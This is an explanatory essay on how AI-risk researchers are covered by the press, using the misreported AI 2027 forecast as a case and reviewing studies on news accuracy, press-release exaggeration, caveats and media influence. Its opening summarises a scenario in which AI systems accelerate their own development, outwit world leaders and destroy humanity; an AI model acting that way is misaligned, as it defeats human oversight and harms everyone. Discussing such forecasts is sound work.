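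The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario combined a blunt story with an uncertain forecast. In it, AI systems take over coding, speed up their own development and become superintelligent during 2027, then outwit world leaders and destroy humanity. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*, and it caused a stir among AI researchers and the media. A paper whose title stressed the uncertainty of its forecasts would probably not have reached him.

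### AI 2027 and the seven-year delay

The authors also became identified with the year in the title, though they had signalled doubt from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* announced the scenario with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In December 2025 the group produced a new forecasting model, and the following month several outlets reported that its leader, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had pushed back his timeline for AI catastrophe. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer". TechCentral.ie reported that the new date for superintelligence was 2034.

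The mistake came from mixing up two ways of summarising an uncertain forecast. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. Suppose someone gives AGI (artificial general intelligence) a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027. The chances add up to 48% by the end of 2029 and 58% by the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030. A reporter who compares this person's mode from last year with their median from this year will report a three-year delay even though the forecast hasn't changed.

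The 2027 date in the headlines was a mode, meaning the single most likely year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records past forecasts, so readers can compare medians with medians, which is fairer.

| Forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence, as the headlines implied | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
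| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | End of 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Median for AGI of his co-author Eli Lifland | 2031 | Start of 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The milestones differ, because the group uses AGI to mean AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, and superintelligence is a further step. So the gap between seven years and two and a half doesn't measure how wrong the headlines were. But Kokotajlo's own forecast had moved much less than readers would have guessed, and his median had never been as early as 2027 since the scenario came out.

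The AI Futures Project said that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had wrongly implied that the authors were confident about 2027. Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) began by stating that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The project also said that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror had mistakenly compared the old mode with the new model's output at median settings, and had treated the forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's when it used Lifland's settings.

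The authors conceded that the comparison was "tricky" because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. Other readers had been confused too. The website had always explained whose settings it used, but the group changed the default settings to Kokotajlo's because he was the one reporters wrote about. It also added a paragraph on uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027.

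The coverage got the direction right. Kokotajlo had written in November 2025 that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave a better measure of the gap in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, putting progress on the things they could count at about 65% of the predicted pace. A reporter could have used that figure to write a simple, accurate story about progress falling behind the forecast, but it was published a month too late for the coverage.

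The "delay" soon went out of date anyway. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Anyone who gives reporters a forecast should attach a date to it ("as of January, my median is..."), because the article will stay online after the forecast changes.

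### What to do about a bad article

Before complaining, a researcher should work out what kind of mistake the reporter has made, because each needs different evidence. A misquotation changes the speaker's words or their meaning, and a recording or email can settle it. The AI Futures Project didn't list any misquotations. Presenting Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's forecast is a factual error, and the explanation on the website proves it. Comparing 2027 with 2034 is misframing. Both numbers came from the group's own work, so a reporter can reply that neither is wrong, and the researcher has to explain why they shouldn't be compared.

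The researcher should write to the reporter first, as soon as possible, and include the sentence at issue, the evidence and a replacement short enough to paste in. The AI Futures Project could have sent something like this invented email:

> Your second paragraph compares 2027, the year we thought most likely, with 2034, which comes from our model with Eli Lifland's settings, not Daniel Kokotajlo's. Daniel's own forecasts are at the link below. Could you change the sentence to "Kokotajlo now sees an even chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030, about two and a half years later than he thought last April"?

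In the email, the researcher acknowledges that the forecast changed, which makes the rest easier to believe. The researcher doesn't accuse the reporter of sensationalism or ask for a new article. If the reporter refuses or doesn't answer, the researcher can send the same evidence to the editor or the corrections desk. Complaints about a headline may have to go to them anyway, because reporters often don't write their own headlines.

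Even a good complaint may not lead to a correction. The AI Futures Project didn't report asking any outlet to correct its article, or that any outlet had done so. In June 2026, the Irish Examiner's story still had its January headline, with no correction in the opening paragraphs.

Researchers can publish a clarification without an editor's agreement. It should be dated, start with what the researcher believes, and link to the evidence. In its post, the AI Futures Project stated its current views before listing errors, and it later added a note at the top pointing to its newer forecasts. A clarification will probably reach far fewer people than the original article did, but reporters who later look up the subject may find the two together.

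Small errors aren't worth an email. If a newspaper rounds METR's 19% slowdown to 20%, METR can let it go, because its own follow-up rounded the figure the same way. But if a newspaper applies the figure to all programmers in 2026, METR should write to the reporter that day.

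## What surveys, accuracy checks and experiments show

Organisations rarely write about coverage that went well, so the cases above can't show how often it goes badly. Finding that out means asking many sources, including those who were happy with their coverage. Researchers have done this mostly in medicine and local news, and only a few experiments deal with AI.

### How researchers rate their dealings with the press

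In 2008, Hans Peter Peters and colleagues published a survey of 1,354 epidemiology and stem cell researchers in France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. Of these, 57% called their latest appearance in the media mostly positive and 6% were unhappy with the journalistic result, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where one of the authors taught. Asking about the latest appearance stops people from picking their worst story. But the survey is 18 years old, and the question leaves out scientists who have always avoided reporters.

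Media work may also help careers. Science Media Centre NZ reports that most of the scientists in its evaluation surveys received more invitations to speak afterwards, and that the publicity helped their collaborations. It gives no percentages or sample size, and it exists to encourage this kind of work.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Trust undone*, Marcinkowski, de Haas and Kohler (2026) surveyed 4,089 scientists at German universities and research institutes in spring 2023. They asked each scientist to imagine a call from a particular kind of news outlet and rate their confidence in the journalist from 1 (not at all confident) to 5 (very confident). Confidence that the journalist would report their information correctly averaged 2.8 for national newspapers and 1.9 for tabloids. Confidence that the journalist would choose the important facts was even lower. Willingness to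 talk to the media at all averaged 2.9, just under the midpoint.

Scientists who disliked the coverage of COVID-19 trusted journalists less, and those who trusted journalists less were less willing to talk to them. Marcinkowski and colleagues measured all of this in one survey, though, so they can't tell whether distrust makes scientists unwilling to talk or whether scientists who are already unwilling use distrust to justify it. Only 9% of those invited completed the questionnaire.

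The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because they asked different questions. Peters asked respondents about something that had happened to them, while the German team asked for a prediction based on what they had "experienced or heard", which could include colleagues' bad experiences. Scientists seem to think worse of the press in general than of their own last interview. That may explain part of the disagreement between Oliver Habryka, who had heard about many bad interviews, and Sebastian Schwiecker, who had given 20 or 30 good ones.

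Experts who often talk to journalists also have complaints, but they keep doing it. For *Medicine and the media* (2019), Larsson, Appel and colleagues wrote to 600 medical experts whom news outlets had quoted in 2009. Of the 118 who replied, half dealt with journalists at least ten times a year. Most named headlines and short deadlines as obstacles, and most said their colleagues' opinions were not an obstacle. About half of those who had contacted the media themselves had done so to correct facts in a published story.

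Politics makes all this harder. Researchers in Sweden who had been drawn into environmental disputes told the interviewers for *Coping with an antagonistic climate* that misrepresentation was common. One outlet reused a researcher's quotes in a different context, and politicians used another researcher's simplified message against an environmental organisation. The interviewees were chosen because they had worked in hostile conditions, so their accounts show what can happen but not how often.

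### How often coverage is wrong

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley cut 1,000 articles out of three local newspapers and asked the people cited in them to mark the errors. Researchers still use his method. Scott Maier, a former reporter, applied it to 14 American newspapers in a study published in 2005 and got answers about 3,287 stories, a response rate of 68%. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports a 2008 survey that used the same method. It received 504 answers from Switzerland, half the number requested, but too few from Italy to rely on.

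| What the source reported | US stories | Swiss stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one factual error | 48% | 60% |
| Misquoted | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| Headline wrong | 14.7% | 26.6% |
| Quotes distorted | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 34.5% |
| Story sensationalised | 18.3% | 21.0% |
| Story understated | 10.6% | 4.7% |

The rows overlap because one story can have several faults. Maier counted the first three as factual errors and the last four as subjective ones, meaning that the source found the story misleading even if every fact in it was right. About one American source in five reported a misquotation, so the fear of being misquoted has a basis. But those sources rated the misquotation at 3.0 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), and only 3% of all American sources said they would be reluctant to talk to the newspaper again. Missing information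 was more common than misquotation, and a source can do something about it during the interview.

When asked why the errors had happened, sources most often said that the reporter hadn't understood the subject. They blamed misinformation from the source for fewer than 1% of the flawed American stories, perhaps because they were reluctant to blame themselves. Reporters and sources often disagree about what counts as an error, and an older American study found that sources judge a reporter they know more leniently. Of the American sources, 12% were experts, 37% were government officials and 19% were business people.

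Maier's follow-up study looked for corrections in 10 American newspapers, whose sources had found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, according to Slate. The newspapers corrected 23 of those stories, just under 2%. Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about the error. Sources reported complaining about 130 stories, but the newspapers corrected only four of them.

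That is discouraging for anyone about to send a correction email, but the study has limits. Most of the errors were small, and a print newspaper had to find space for a correction the next day. A reporter can now change a sentence on a website in a minute. Some outlets do this silently, so a count of published corrections would miss it. The outlet's habits also seem to matter a great deal. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. A researcher with a serious complaint should probably check whether the outlet has a corrections desk and, if so, copy it on the first email.

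### Where exaggeration begins

Scientists tend to blame reporters for hype. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked this by comparing the journal article, the university's press release and the news coverage for each finding. They used 462 health-related releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 and 668 news stories about them, and counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

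A third of the releases about correlations made a stronger causal claim than the paper did, for example by turning "wine drinkers have more cancer" into "wine causes cancer". When the release did this, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The pattern was similar for advice to readers (58% versus 17%) and for animal findings presented as though they applied to people (86% versus 10%).

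This doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. A scientist who oversells a result to the press office may also oversell it to a reporter, and some findings may be easy to overstate. The exaggerated releases also got little extra coverage. Of those with an inflated causal claim, 57% got at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) found the same link between exaggeration in releases and in news in material from 2014 and 2015, and again no sign that exaggeration attracted more coverage.

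For an experiment reported in *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) persuaded nine British press offices to send them 312 press releases shortly before publication. They randomly assigned each release to receive suggested edits or a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". One kind of edit matched the causal wording to the evidence, using "may" or "is linked to" for correlations. The other added a sentence saying whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices often rejected the changes.

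Among releases assigned to the wording edits, 56% of the resulting news had headlines that matched the evidence, compared with 52% for the other releases. The difference was small, partly because many of the unedited releases were already cautious. The edits didn't reduce coverage, and 55% of releases made the news either way. The gap in headlines is much larger, 60% against 32%, when releases are compared by their final wording instead of their assigned group, but that comparison is not randomized.

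News stories were less likely to repeat a press release's caveats than its cautious verbs. When a release contained an explicit caveat about cause and effect, only 20% of the resulting news stories had one. When it didn't, almost none did. A researcher who wants journalists to report a limit should therefore put it in the main claim ("in early 2025, experienced developers..."), as METR did with its chart title, and not in a separate sentence.

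A good press release lowers the risk of exaggeration but doesn't remove it, because journalists also add their own. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* examined the news site of the German physicians' journal. Of 100 headlines with a matching press release, 78 stated flatly that one thing caused another, but only 32 of the 78 matching releases did the same. But a computer analysis of hundreds of thousands of articles and papers, described by Poynter, suggested that journalists often understate findings, perhaps because they think it safer.

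### Whether caution costs attention or trust

Caveats may put off fewer readers than many researchers suspect. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, gave people news reports with and without caveats such as a call for further research. Readers of the versions with caveats thought the scientists were more cautious, but found the reports just as interesting and easy to follow.

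Expressing uncertainty may be more of a disadvantage on social media. An analysis of more than two million posts about scientific findings, followed by an experiment, found that people shared the more uncertain messages less often. Reading a report in a study is different from choosing to share it, so both results can be right. Researchers who want to spread a claim online therefore have to weigh expressing uncertainty against the possibility that fewer people will share the claim.

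*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review for health communicators, found that admitting a study's limits usually doesn't reduce trust and sometimes raises it. A numerical range tends to harm trust less than a vague remark that "there is some uncertainty around this estimate". Open disagreement between experts does more harm. In one experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, people who had first heard an uncertain estimate lost less trust in the official who gave it when the vaccine turned out to work less well than expected. A forecaster who expects to revise a date has the same reason to give a range, as the AI 2027 headlines showed.

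Advice not to repeat a myth when correcting it also needs care, because experiments have mostly failed to find the harm it is meant to prevent. People tend to rate a statement as truer once they have heard it before, so psychologists once worried that a correction could backfire by making the myth more familiar. Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer reviewed the experiments in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020) and concluded that such backfires were not a reliable finding. In a 2017 experiment by Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky, corrections that restated the false claim worked better than those that avoided it, presumably because readers could tell what was being corrected.

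So a researcher can name a misconception without fear of spreading it, as long as they also correct it. The advice against saying "I'm not a doomer" still holds, because an editor can print the denial without the question that prompted it.

### Whether coverage changes minds or policy

People can learn about a risk from a news story without worrying about it, and those who worry may not support a law to address it. Even if they do, legislators can ignore that support. There is less evidence about each step than about the one before it.

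Awareness is the easiest thing to change. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about threats to humanity's survival, questioned American and Dutch participants before and after showing them articles and videos about AI risk, and found that awareness rose. Its founder has since said that a leading AI professor speaking on a channel people trust seems to work best, and that longer items have more effect. But people who have just watched a video about extinction can guess what answer is expected, and the Observatory has an interest in the result. The tests also can't show how much people remember a month later.

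Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran larger and better controlled tests of concern about AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

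This answers, at least for individual readers, the common objection that interviews about extinction draw attention away from problems people already have. An editor with space for one AI story, or a committee with time for one hearing, may still have to choose between the two subjects. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study editors or committees.

*How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), by Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White, reports the best experiment on public debate, though it wasn't about AI. The researchers recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, and groups of them agreed to publish stories on a chosen policy subject in a week the researchers picked at random. Over that week, Twitter posts about the wider policy area increased by about 63% of a normal day's volume. Opinion in those posts also shifted about two percentage points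 towards the articles' point of view. That is a large response to a few small outlets, but people who post about policy aren't typical voters, and one quote in one article would do much less than several outlets publishing together.

No comparable experiment exists for changes in the law, so the evidence comes from case studies. In *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), the political scientist Andrew Rich argued that American experts have the most influence early, while policymakers are still defining the problem. Think tanks often get most of their publicity later, when politicians have taken sides and want material to support their positions. Rich also thought that openly ideological think tanks had made officials trust experts less by seeking publicity. Press mentions are therefore a poor measure of influence, and a well-connected group may get both press mentions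 and meetings with legislators because legislators already know it.

Firmer evidence supports a more modest benefit. *Effective communications strategies to increase the impact of environmental health research* linked media attention to more scientific citations. Important papers attract both reporters and citations, so some of that link would exist without any press work.

### What carries over to AI

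Of these findings, the ones about press releases probably apply best to AI. AI reporters are as short of time as health reporters, and they also work from other people's summaries. In AI the summary may be a blog post, a chart or a thread by the lead author, so the researcher often controls it more directly than a biologist controls a university press release. If the summary overstates the result, the news coverage is likely to overstate it too.

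Maier's exact percentages don't transfer to AI coverage, since they come from local newspapers of 20 years ago. His sources mainly attributed errors to reporters not understanding the subject, which is likely to matter more for AI than for a council meeting. Low correction rates seem to come from how newsrooms work, and there's no obvious reason AI stories would be different.

The 57% satisfaction figure for biomedical researchers is a weaker guide. A stem cell scientist explaining her own paper is rarely opposed by a large company or a political party. An interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside AI models, might expect a similar experience when she explains a new method. A policy researcher who criticises a company or backs a bill is closer to the Swedish researchers, and should expect opponents to read the article too.

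AI also has the kind of uncertainty that hurts trust most, because prominent experts disagree in public about whether it could kill everyone. A researcher can tell the reporter which of her claims her critics accept, so that readers learn what both sides agree on as well as where they contradict each other. Adding a range to her own estimate doesn't fix the problem, because the experts still disagree.
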